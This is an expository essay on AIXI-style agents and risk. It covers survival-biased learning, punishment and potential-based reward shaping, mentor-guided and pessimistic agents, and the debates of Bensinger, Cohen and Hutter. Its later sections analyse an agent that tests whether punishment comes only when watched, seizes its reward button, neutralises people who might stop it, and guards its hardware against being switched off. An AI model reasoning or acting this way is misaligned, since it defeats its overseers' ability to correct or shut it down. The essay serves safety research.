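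Under a constant risk of death, a finite sum doesn't show that the differences shrink. The squared difference at step t is weighted by the probability that the agent is still alive, which is 0.9^(t−1), so a squared difference of 0.04 at every step would add up to only 0.4. Under the safe twin, every step has full weight, so the differences must go to 0 for the sum to be finite. The proof therefore shows that its claim holds with probability 1 under the safe twin.

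This result carries over to mortal agents that survive, because when the risk is constant, the twin's probabilities for the first n percepts are the true probabilities given that the agent survives n steps. So among agents that have survived n steps, the share whose estimate of the risk is still above, say, 1 per cent goes to 0 as n grows. Fewer and fewer agents survive, and each survivor still faces a risk of 10 per cent.

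The theorem does apply directly if the agent has a real chance of living forever, but it is then less surprising. If the risk is 10 per cent at the first step and halves at each later one, the agent has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving forever. The true risk also goes to 0, so AIXI's estimate ends up correct. The same is true whenever an agent has a chance of surviving forever, because its risks must then shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

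### The agent that never jumps

All these results concern actions the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at the edge of a cliff, where staying always gives it the same percept and jumping is certain to kill it. They assume that AIXI never jumps, which is right if its starting weights make jumping look worse than staying.

As long as the agent doesn't jump, an environment where jumping is fatal and one where it is harmless make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal". It becomes certain that it will survive if it doesn't jump, but it still believes that a jump might kill it.

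Rescaling can't produce a hypothesis in which the agent survives jumping off the cliff, because every percept after the jump has probability 0 and the formula would divide 0 by 0. Such a hypothesis must specify what the agent would see on the way down and after landing, which may take additional code. When death is probable but not certain, the true environment already describes what a survivor would see.

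### Boldness after survival

Two agents with the same starting beliefs can therefore come to judge the same danger very differently. Suppose a safe routine gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a second routine gives 0.6. The agent thinks it equally likely that the second routine is harmless or that it carries a 10 per cent risk of death after each step. With the discount 0.99^k, using the second routine forever is worth 0.6 if it is harmless and about 0.055 if it isn't. The average is about 0.33, which is less than 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe routine. It then learns nothing about the second routine, so it stays with the safe one forever.

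Suppose a fault makes the safe routine unavailable for 15 steps. If the agent survives, its odds for the dangerous hypothesis will have fallen to about 0.21 to 1, and the second routine will be worth about 0.51. The agent will then prefer the second routine even when the safe one becomes available again. If the danger is real, the agent had about a 1 in 5 chance of surviving those 15 steps, and continuing with the second routine will eventually kill it.

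In this example, an agent that starts with the dangerous routine will never learn to switch to the safe one, because each percept makes the dangerous routine look safer. It could learn caution only from evidence other than its own survival, such as damage that it associates with fatal accidents elsewhere.

The agent can also become bolder about dangers it has never faced. Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that a narrow ledge and an electric fence are both dangerous, 0.25 to only the fence being dangerous, and 0.25 to neither being dangerous. If a dangerous ledge kills with probability 0.1 per crossing, 44 safe crossings almost eliminate the first hypothesis. The robot's probability that the fence is dangerous then falls from 0.75 to about 0.5, although it has never touched the fence.

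This strengthens one of the arguments about the anvil. An AIXI that avoids every serious risk keeps whatever caution it started with, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep taking risks, and as long as it survives, it becomes more confident that they were harmless.

### Error or correct conditioning

Martin and colleagues call the falling estimate counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect. Such an effect occurs when the conditions for observing something also limit what there is to observe. People disagree about whether survivors should correct for it.

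Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the risk of extinction from the past will underestimate it. In their simplest model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. People who are alive afterwards should believe that an eruption occurred with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

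For P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches 0. They conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone. Rescaling by their formula also produces the safe twin of this world, in which eruptions occur with probability 1/11 and never kill everyone.

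The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) rejects the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, where he argues that it fails to count people's survival as evidence. Humanity's chance of lasting 44 periods would be about 4 in a trillion if P were 0.5, but about 2 in 100 if P were 1/11. Survivors who find eruptions in 1/11 of a long record should therefore estimate P at about 1/11, without multiplying by 5.5.

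Thomas supports this with the case of a Martian who was never in danger and studies the Earth's history. He argues that once the Martian and a human share the same record, they have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died.

His argument also applies to AIXI. Suppose an engineer starts with the same equal weights as the agent in the table and watches it survive 44 steps. About 10 of 1,000 machines would survive that long in the risky environment, compared with all 1,000 in the safe twin. The engineer should therefore put the chance that the agent is in the risky environment at about 1 in 100, and a surviving agent with no other information is right to do the same.

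But Thomas assumes that the survivors already know Q, the chance of surviving an eruption. AIXI would have to learn it, and its own record can mislead it. Each time it survives an eruption, the odds that eruptions are harmless, rather than deadly with probability 0.9, grow by a factor of 10. After four eruptions, they have grown by a factor of 10,000. So AIXI can learn from its own record how often it will see eruptions if it survives, but if eruptions are deadly, it needs other evidence to learn that.

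Some of the dispute comes from uncertainty about which observer one is. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two common assumptions. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence supports hypotheses that make it more likely, which tends to favour large populations. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were drawn at random from a group of observers, which tends to favour small ones. If an agent treated its present step as a random draw from all the steps of its life, an early step would be evidence for a short life and so for a risky environment. AIXI does not reason this way, because its history begins at step 1 and so it knows how long it has been running. Its weights depend only on how well each environment has predicted its percepts.

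The update is therefore correct, given AIXI's starting weights. The danger is that AIXI can't receive the evidence of its own death. If the engineer sees the machine die, he becomes certain that the environment is the risky one. Averaged over both outcomes, his belief in the risky environment stays at 0.5, as it should. The machine only ever experiences the outcome that lowers its belief, so its mistakes about fatal risks are always overconfident, and it can't survive the outcome that would correct them.

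Designers who study only the machines that survive can misjudge how dangerous an environment is. Thomas compares two ways of investigating a Mediterranean diet. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns little from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack, because he would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have strong evidence for the diet. A machine's own record is like that of someone picked when young, but a designer who runs 1,000 machines and reads only the records of the 10 survivors is like the person who sought out centenarians. If the designer gives those 10 machines the records of the 990 that stopped, they have good evidence that their environment is risky, which none of them could have obtained from its own survival.

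## Punishment, reward shaping and human supervision

AIXI can learn from a fall in reward as it approaches death, though not from death itself. Hutter suggested that a person could watch AIXI's decisions and press a reward button whenever it does the right thing. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia adds a punishment button. When AIXI starts to lift the anvil, the watcher lowers its reward a little, and when it walks away from the rim of a volcano, the watcher raises it a little. Sensors in a robot's body could also lower the reward automatically whenever they register heat, pressure or strain.

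### Pain before understanding

AIXI can respond to such signals without knowing what an anvil would do to its processor. Suppose a robot that normally earns 0.5 per step receives 0.4 at two metres from a furnace, 0.2 at one metre and 0 at the door. After a few approaches, the simplest program that fits its record will probably be one in which the reward falls as the heat rises. AIXI then keeps away from furnaces unless it expects something in return, even if it expects its percepts to continue forever. The engineers only have to connect the sensors to the reward, without specifying which objects make up AIXI's body. AIXI can work out later what the signals have in common.

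Pain protects people in a similar way. One commenter under Bensinger's post described it as an imperfect signal that still trains most people not to do suicidally stupid things. Some people who can't feel pain have blinded themselves by poking an eye to see how others would react, or have died jumping off a roof to impress friends. Others walk on an injured foot until the sores turn septic and they lose the leg. These people can understand that they have bodies and will die, but that understanding doesn't reliably protect them. This weakens Bensinger's argument that human caution points to a better theory of reasoning, because much of that caution may come from pain.

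Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving or drinking too much. He argued that when people don't reason about death, they rely on evolution having prepared them for the danger. He thought an AI that couldn't reason about its own death would need a lot of improvised supervision and punishment, as a young child does, and that this would limit its ability to outperform humans.

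Some dangers also come without warning. Trainers can punish AIXI for going near a cliff if its task is to cure cancer, but if it has to rescue mountain climbers, it must work at the edge, where one wrong movement can be fatal. Memory tampering poses a similar problem, because AIXI might erase its record of the punishment along with everything else. Xia proposes punishing AIXI as it gets close to such an act, but this works only for acts the trainers can foresee.

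### Learning what the trainers fear

Bensinger's first objection is that this training teaches AIXI to predict what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. Xia replies that AIXI generalises extremely well, so after punishments for eight deadly things, it should predict the ninth quite well.

Xia is right about dangers that the trainers would recognise. But the eight examples fit two rules. Under the first, the reward falls when the hardware is at risk. Under the second, it falls when a trainer notices the risk. The rules give different predictions only for dangers that the trainers overlook, such as an electrical fault that nobody can see. The second rule is correct in those cases, so the better AIXI predicts, the more accurately it learns what its trainers miss. Greater intelligence doesn't protect AIXI from these dangers, because it has no reason to avoid a danger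 that it expects to go unpunished, unless it has learned in some other way that the danger reduces its reward.

Likewise, if trainers reward AIXI for upgrading its hardware, it learns which upgrades please them. Bensinger therefore doubts that its intelligence would help much with upgrades the trainers don't already understand.

The commenter christopherj proposed making the hardware part of the agent's goal. The designers would multiply the agent's utility by zero if a certain computer stopped working, or if certain data changed without passing a check. Christopherj expected this agent to behave as if it had an extreme and dangerous fear of death, even if it had no concept of death. Another commenter thought it would probably avoid dropping an anvil on itself but would never improve itself. The proposal removes the trainers' judgement from the reward, but the designers must still specify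 the computer in terms the agent can apply when it is only beginning to learn about the world.

### How large a punishment must be

Bensinger's second objection is that, despite a small punishment, AIXI might suspect there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and jump to find out.

Suppose AIXI has the discount 0.99^k and earns 0.5 per step. It gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that it will earn 1 forever after the leap, and otherwise expects the leap to change nothing. The discounts sum to 100, so without normalization staying is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. A reward of 1 forever would be worth 100, which is 50 more. The expected gain from the leap is therefore

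0.1 × 50 = 5.

A trainer who sets the reward to 0 for one step takes away 0.5, a tenth of that gain. If the reward instead falls gradually as a warning, to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 over five steps, AIXI loses about 1.5 in total and still leaps.

The trainer could hold the reward at 0 for longer as AIXI approaches the edge. Ten steps are just enough. They cost AIXI about 4.8, and because they also postpone the leap, they reduce its expected gain to about 4.5. The number of steps depends on how strongly AIXI believes in the reward below:

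| Weight on a reward of 1 forever | Expected gain from the leap | Steps at zero reward needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 41 |
| 1 | 50 | 69 |

Trainers can make the same punishment more effective by keeping AIXI's usual reward high. If AIXI normally earns 0.9 per step, the leap can improve its reward by only 0.1 per step. With a weight of 0.1, the expected gain is 1, and a punishment of two steps at zero reward is enough to prevent the leap.

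The trainers can also threaten to punish AIXI after the leap. The threat doesn't affect the hypothesis that makes the leap attractive, since that hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 forever. It can deter AIXI only by lowering the reward that AIXI expects under the other hypotheses, in which the trainers can still reach it.

Xia answers the objection by proposing a very large punishment. Bensinger estimates that it might have to equal the sum of the highest rewards AIXI could still receive, which is 100 in this example. Xia thinks this would be much closer to what the designers want, but Bensinger warns that avoiding the punishment might then dominate everything AIXI does. If a rescue robot sees a 2 per cent chance that a trainer will mistake its work at the edge for an attempt to jump, a punishment of 100 gives each rescue an expected loss of 2, which is as much reward as the robot receives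 in four ordinary steps.

Negative rewards can also make an agent prefer death, which has an implicit value of 0. Suppose an agent expects −1 per step for the next 41 steps and 0.5 per step afterwards. The total is slightly below 0, so the agent prefers the leap to the punishment if it knows that the leap is fatal. Trainers can avoid this by lowering rewards towards 0 but never below it.

### Infinite punishment and a simulated hell

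Xia also suggests punishments that increase hyperbolically as AIXI approaches the edge. For example, AIXI might receive −1 at one metre from the edge, −10 at ten centimetres and −100 at one centimetre, and conclude that reaching the edge brings an infinite punishment.

Bensinger objects that AIXI's way of weighing hypotheses doesn't work with unlimited punishments. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, but a slightly longer program can describe a far larger punishment. Suppose that for every number n, some program needs n additional bits and predicts a punishment of 4ⁿ. Its contribution to the expected punishment is 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ, so longer programs contribute more and the total is infinite. The most far-fetched threats then determine what AIXI does. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason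 enough to believe in God. Xia withdraws the suggestion of unlimited punishments and returns to large but limited ones.

Xia also suggests changing what AIXI expects after death. The designers would run AIXI in a simulation of hell before connecting it to its body. AIXI might infer that it will return to hell if something destroys its body, in which case it would protect its body as carefully as an agent that feared death.

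Bensinger doubts that the false belief would remain confined to this subject. The simplest program that produces both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in many other ways, and AIXI would act on those differences too. Xia answers that AIXI would test such errors and discard them. Bensinger replies that if AIXI is willing to test its beliefs about hell, it may discover that hell has nothing to do with its body, and that if the threat of hell deters it from testing them, the related errors may also survive.

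The second possibility could happen with AIXI. A dogmatic prior controls AIXI through a similar threat. The threat keeps its weight in AIXI's beliefs because AIXI never takes the actions that would refute it. The threat of a terrible enough hell might therefore protect AIXI's body for a long time. The designers would then have an agent whose false beliefs they can't fully predict, in surroundings they may not have foreseen.

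Bensinger prefers an agent that starts with accurate beliefs. He cites Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with a reasonable understanding of the world and almost any goal has a reason to avoid death, because survival helps it achieve the goal. An agent that starts with only a fear of death is much less likely to correct its understanding.

Xia also proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a reliable sign of imminent death. Bensinger objects that the programmers would then have to list in advance every sequence of images that a camera might record just before the agent dies.

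### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

A more ordinary problem with incremental rewards is that an agent can collect them without doing what they were meant to encourage. If AIXI loses 0.1 reward for each step towards a volcano and gains 0.2 for each step away, it can accumulate reward by walking back and forth. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to do both by turning in circles.

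Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner towards good behaviour. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of it that makes such profits impossible. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the additional reward

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount per step, such as 0.99. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof. The potential of each state along the way enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. After T steps, the discounted sum of the additional rewards is

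γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original rewards, no other reward for moving between states guarantees this in every environment.

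For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't stop the agent from doing something it already judges optimal. Suppose the potential is 0 at three metres from the cliff edge, −1 at two metres, −2 at one metre and −3 at the edge. AIXI receives a penalty of a little under 1 for each of the three steps to the edge. If it leaps and expects to land somewhere with a potential of 0, it also expects a reward of 3 on landing. Discounted to the start of the walk, the penalties and the reward are both worth 2.91, so they cancel out and the leap is as attractive as before.

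If AIXI dies instead, it never receives the refund. Bahrpeyma notes that for tasks that end, the guarantee requires a final potential that doesn't depend on the agent's last action, usually 0. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking this condition changes the behaviour the agent eventually learns. Trainers who keep the 3 therefore add a real penalty for dying. But the penalty deters AIXI only to the extent that it expects to die. In this example, AIXI expects to land and receive the refund.

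Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns the best policy in one environment, while AIXI maximises its expected reward over many. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) gives a version for Bayesian agents that are uncertain about their environment. In this version, the state includes everything the agent has experienced, so the potential may depend on the whole history. Additional rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best Bayesian behaviour if and only if they are potential-based. The theorem covers a narrower class of environments than AIXI's, but the cancellation works for histories in general as long as the percepts continue. Even a potential that depends on everything AIXI has learned would therefore not remove its reason to leap.

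The proof for Bayesian agents assumes that the agent adds the shaping rewards internally. Rewards from a trainer's button reach AIXI as percepts, so they can also change its beliefs. If AIXI has been penalised for many steps towards the edge and has never seen a leap restore the lost reward, it may expect an even larger penalty for leaping. That expectation might stop it from leaping, but it would be a mistake about the reward rule, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI will make this mistake.

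Shaping can help simpler learners more than it helps AIXI. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial estimates. Low estimates near the cliff can keep such a learner away from it while it gains experience elsewhere. AIXI has no such table, because it calculates every value from its beliefs.

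Trainers could also gradually reduce the punishments. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) mentions one such method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which reduces the additional rewards so that they no longer affect the best policy by the end of training. AIXI would then have its original reason to leap again, unless it had learned by then that there was nothing to gain at the bottom.

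To prevent the leap, the trainers need a penalty that they don't refund, and this changes the agent's goal. They may want that change, since the original reward ignored the loss of the robot. But the penalty also applies when leaping is right. A penalty of 6 prevents the original leap, which has an expected gain of 5, and also a safe leap to reach a stranded climber if the rescue is worth 5.

### When nobody is watching

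Bensinger's third objection is that AIXI learns to link punishment to the people who give it. It notices that a hand moves towards the button before every punishment and suspects that there would be no punishment without the hand, so it has a reason to test this when it is alone.

Suppose AIXI still sees an expected gain of 5 in leaping, but believes that approaching the edge will cost it more than that. It gives a weight w to the hypothesis that punishments come only when somebody is watching. When it is alone, it can take one step towards the edge. If the punishment comes anyway, AIXI loses 0.5 and turns back. If no punishment comes, it can go on and leap. Ignoring the short delay, the test is worthwhile if

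w · 5 > (1 − w) · 0.5,

that is, if w is above about 9 per cent.

If trainers are always present, both hypotheses make the same predictions and w doesn't change. A single lapse in supervision can change it greatly. Suppose w is 5 per cent, and the robot slips towards the edge while the trainer is out of the room, but its reward doesn't change. If this had only a 1 per cent chance under the hypothesis that the edge always brings a punishment, w rises to about 84 per cent.

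The trainers could watch through a hidden camera and punish AIXI when it believes it is alone. This would lower w as long as AIXI didn't find the camera. Automatic sensors answer the objection better, because their signals don't depend on anyone's attention. But they react only to the conditions their designers chose, and AIXI may learn that it can cover or disconnect them.

One of the AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's work was more optimistic about human trainers. They could teach AIXI as adults teach children, using very bad rewards for dangerous experiments and deception where necessary. Over time, they might also teach it to do some dangerous things safely. The specialist thought it fortunate that AIXI is not guaranteed to approach the best behaviour in every environment, because an agent with that guarantee would have to keep testing what its trainers had taught it. AIXI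 may instead settle on a view of the world that fits everything it sees and that only untried actions would refute. The trainers might need to keep control only until then. The specialist thought some strategies could work indefinitely but might be very hard to carry out over long periods.

The example supports both halves of this view. As long as w stays below 9 per cent, AIXI doesn't run the test, however many opportunities it has. But the trainers can't see w, and each mistake they make in front of AIXI may raise it. Teaching is also easier when AIXI expects little gain from the forbidden act. If the expected gain from the leap is 0.5 instead of 5, AIXI doesn't run the test unless w is above 50 per cent.

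### Seizing the reward channel

An agent that learns how its trainers give rewards also learns how it could give them to itself. Bensinger expects that AIXI, given enough time, would realise that the best way to maximise its reward is to take control of the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. This would not be a mistake on AIXI's part, because its goal is to receive high rewards, and its trainers' intentions matter to it only if they affect those rewards.

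Suppose AIXI receives an average reward of b per step under supervision. If it seizes the reward button, it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it fails, the trainers permanently reduce its reward to 0. Ignoring the time the attempt takes, AIXI will try if its chance of success is greater than b. At b = 0.5 it needs better than even odds, but at b = 0.2 a chance of 21 per cent is enough. Frequent punishment lowers b, so strict trainers give AIXI more reason to try to seize the button.

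Ring and Orseau's delusion box represents the same shortcut. They compare a reward maximiser that uses the box to a person who takes drugs, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. It can therefore keep planning against anything that threatens its supply of reward.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents with other goals that have access to the delusion box, which lets an agent write its own percepts. An agent that tries to predict its percepts uses the box to make them predictable, and one that tries to obtain a certain observation uses the box to produce it. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little about the outside world from percepts it has written itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI.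 But trainers couldn't direct it with rewards, so it wouldn't be a supervised AIXI.

The commenter jimrandomh blamed the problem of self-knowledge on defining an agent's goal in terms of what it receives through a sensory channel. If the goal instead concerned the state of the world in the agent's model, the agent could find itself in that model and the problem would disappear. Bensinger likewise argued that an agent that values things in the outside world won't deliberately deceive itself, because it doesn't expect self-deception to improve the world. Matheist asked how anyone could build such an agent when it has direct access only to its perceptions. A reward button avoids this difficulty, but it gives the agent a reason to seize the button.

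Controlling the button also changes how AIXI treats the anvil. Once it receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, it has no reward to gain from experimenting. Even a tiny weight on the hypothesis that the anvil would end its rewards is then enough to make it leave the anvil alone. It also has a reason to guard the button, the power supply and other equipment it knows its rewards depend on. The trainers wanted AIXI to protect its hardware, but it would now protect that hardware from them too, because they could take back the button or switch AIXI off. It could still die in an accident if it had never learned that its rewards depended on its processor.

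## Leaving risky exploration to a mentor, and acting on pessimism

Trainers who punish dangerous acts have to recognise the danger first, while a mentor who takes over the controls only has to avoid it. Cohen and colleagues point out that a human mentor may never carry out some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if he couldn't recognise them as dangerous. If the trainers can reliably spot risky actions, though, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let them block those actions and otherwise leave the agent alone.

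Cohen is blunter in an online post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He says a person or some other trusted party should explore instead. One reader asked why he didn't recommend Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI, which can decide that an experiment is too risky. He replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so we can infer little from this kind of optimality about how much an agent will explore or learn. Such an agent still has to trade knowledge against safety, and "parents" may be able to guide it to places where the tradeoff is less severe. Human parents try to do this by arranging a child's surroundings so that the child can break an arm but not its neck.

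### How Mentee decides when to ask

Mentee is Cohen and colleagues' attempt to build such an agent. It keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its mentor's policy. It updates the first after every percept, and the second only after steps in which the mentor acted. At each step it does the following:

1. It considers spans of one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor acted throughout each span.
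2. It combines these amounts into a probability of deferring to the mentor, and decides at random with that probability.
3. If it defers, the mentor picks the action. If it doesn't, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI would.

The amount learned is the information gain, which here covers changes to both sets of beliefs. If G(m, k) is the expected gain from a span of m steps that began k steps ago, the probability of deferring is

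Σ over m ≥ 1, Σ over k from 0 to m − 1, of 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)}.

The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. The weights are 1/2 for spans of one step, 1/6 for two steps, 1/12 for three steps and so on, adding up to 1. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain about 1 bit per step from spans of every length that matters, it defers with a probability of about 10 per cent. When the expected gain has fallen to 0.01 bits per step, it defers about once in 1,000 steps. Mentee includes spans that began a few steps ago because some discoveries take several steps, such as walking round a corner to look into a room. Including these spans keeps the probability of deferring high for long enough to give the mentor a chance of finishing.

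### What Mentee's theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove two results, both with probability 1. Mentee's probability of deferring goes to 0, and in the long run the value of its policy is at least that of its mentor's:

lim inf [V^Mentee(h) − V^mentor(h)] ≥ 0.

The proofs assume that the environment's probabilities are computable, that Mentee's starting beliefs include the mentor's true policy and have finite uncertainty, and that Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, as it is with the discount 0.99^k. They don't require the mentor to be good at the task.

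Mentee's deferral fades, as Inq's exploration does, because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what the mentor's policy would earn. If its own policy earned less, Mentee would notice and change its behaviour.

The second theorem has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current position, so it still holds if Mentee has fallen into a trap. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee explores safely if the mentor does. They acknowledge that Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself on a step when it is maximising reward.

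The anvil problem arises on such steps. If Mentee has the mistaken beliefs that led an agent to value a fatal experiment at 0.55 and its safe routine at 0.5, it runs the experiment on its own initiative. It doesn't ask the mentor more often beforehand, because a mentor who would never run the experiment can't reveal its result, and so Mentee expects no extra information from asking. The theorem about destruction or incapacitation doesn't apply to Mentee, because the theorem depends on exploration that the agent can't refuse. But Mentee has no more protection against false beliefs than AIXI has.

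### The experiment with traps

Mentee was tested on the grid where the three exploring agents fell into traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. For each of the 100 cells, Mentee considered all 15 non-empty sets of the four directions that the mentor might be choosing from. This gave 15^100 possible policies, which Mentee could handle because it treated each cell separately. With η at 0.1, it always asked the mentor when it expected to gain at least 10 bits of information.

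Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps (± 2.5 percentage points) and earned a higher average reward than the mentor and the three exploring agents. The mentor's random walk led away from the reward dispensers as often as towards them, whereas Mentee could return to a dispenser once it had found one. Mentee was slow to return after the mentor had led it away, partly because its planning method was approximate. Cohen and colleagues got similar results with several other random seeds.

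The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of false beliefs, because Mentee's estimate of how common traps are was nearly right from the start. The penalty for a trap was also large enough to give a reward maximiser good reason to avoid unknown cells without help. The comparison didn't include a plain reward maximiser like AIXI. Such an agent might also have avoided the traps, though it would probably have found fewer dispensers.

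### An agent that assumes the worst

To protect an agent from its optimism, we have to change how it evaluates actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent with a parameter β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent lists environments from highest to lowest current weight, stopping once the weights add up to more than β. It scores each policy by its lowest value across the listed environments, then follows the policy with the highest score.

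In the earlier example with two programs, AIXI dropped the anvil because the program that predicted a higher reward afterwards had a weight of 8/9, against 1/9 for the one that predicted an end of percepts. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 also drops it, because its shortlist contains only the more probable program. With β = 0.95, the shortlist also includes the program that predicts the ending, so the drop scores 0 and the agent doesn't drop the anvil. If that program were 20 bits longer than the other, β would have to be above about 0.999999 to prevent the drop.

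A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better policies. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one environment and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs, and calculates what that policy would earn there. If this value exceeds its own pessimistic score by more than a random margin, it asks. If the margin is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with a score of 0.5 that calculates a value of 0.9 has a 20 per cent chance of asking. It also asks whenever its own score is 0, which means that every policy looks disastrous in some environment on the shortlist.

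Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, like Mentee, does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and that the probability that it asks the mentor goes to 0. They assume that its starting beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.

### Events without precedent

The pessimistic agent also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent dropping an anvil on its own processor, there is an environment that makes the same predictions as the true environment μ until the event occurs, and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no observation can change the relative weight of the two environments.

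If the counterpart is on the shortlist, any policy that would cause the event at the next step scores 0. The agent therefore does something else, or asks the mentor if every policy scores 0. The counterpart is certain to be on the shortlist whenever its weight is above 1 − β. Cohen and Hutter show that observations will probably not reduce the weight of the truth, and with it the weight of the counterpart, by a large factor. From this they derive their bound. The probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

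(1 − β) / w,

where w is the starting weight of the counterpart.

The guarantee requires that some program can detect the event from the history and the latest action, and that this program runs fast enough for the counterpart to belong to the class of environments the agent considers. The designers don't have to write the program, define death or list the warning signs, so Bensinger's objection to deleting hypotheses of reward after death doesn't apply. The guarantee even covers catastrophes that nobody notices at the time.

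However, the required β can be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. In a realistic world w would be far smaller, because the counterpart's description has to include the whole true environment. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first. As the true environment gains weight, its counterpart gains weight in proportion, until w depends mainly on the number of bits needed to describe the event.

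### The price of pessimism

The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. The true environment also has a counterpart in which mixing two particular chemicals for the first time brings zero reward forever. If this event has a simple enough description, the agent avoids it, even if the mixture would cure a disease. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first experiment of each simple kind to its mentor.

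Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform a human mentor by a modest margin. They argue informally that people often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain, and that an agent with a β of 0.99 would exploit them. But an agent with a β of 0.99999999 may need to be almost that certain of a pattern before acting on it, and people probably miss fewer such patterns. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments, published by Gaskett in 2003, in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

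The pessimistic agent can provably outdo its mentor in a very simple case. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. Whatever β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half of the time. An observer who compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one will eventually become 99 per cent certain that the coin isn't fair.

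This result also shows a gap in the safety guarantee. The observer's certainty is an unprecedented event that a computer can easily check for. If β is close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't cause this event by its own action, yet the event happens with probability 1. The mentor therefore usually makes the decisive toss, after the agent has made most of the others. The theorem protects against the agent taking the last step towards a catastrophe, but the agent could still prepare one that an unsuspecting mentor completes, unless the preparations are themselves new events simple enough for the agent to avoid.

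Pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing its reward button. Suppose the agent finds two hypotheses plausible. In the first, its reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard, and in the second, it reflects how satisfied the operators are. AIXI may gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. If both hypotheses are on the shortlist, the pessimistic agent values the takeover at no more than the reward the second predicts, which is presumably little. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

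### Counting a fall into a trap

Both of these agents are measured against a mentor who starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the stricter standard of regret measured from the first step. No agent can meet this standard on its own in an environment with traps, so Kosoy lets the agent delegate some of its actions to an advisor.

The advisor must be "sane", meaning that he never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state he takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some fixed ε. He may otherwise act poorly. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour in it.

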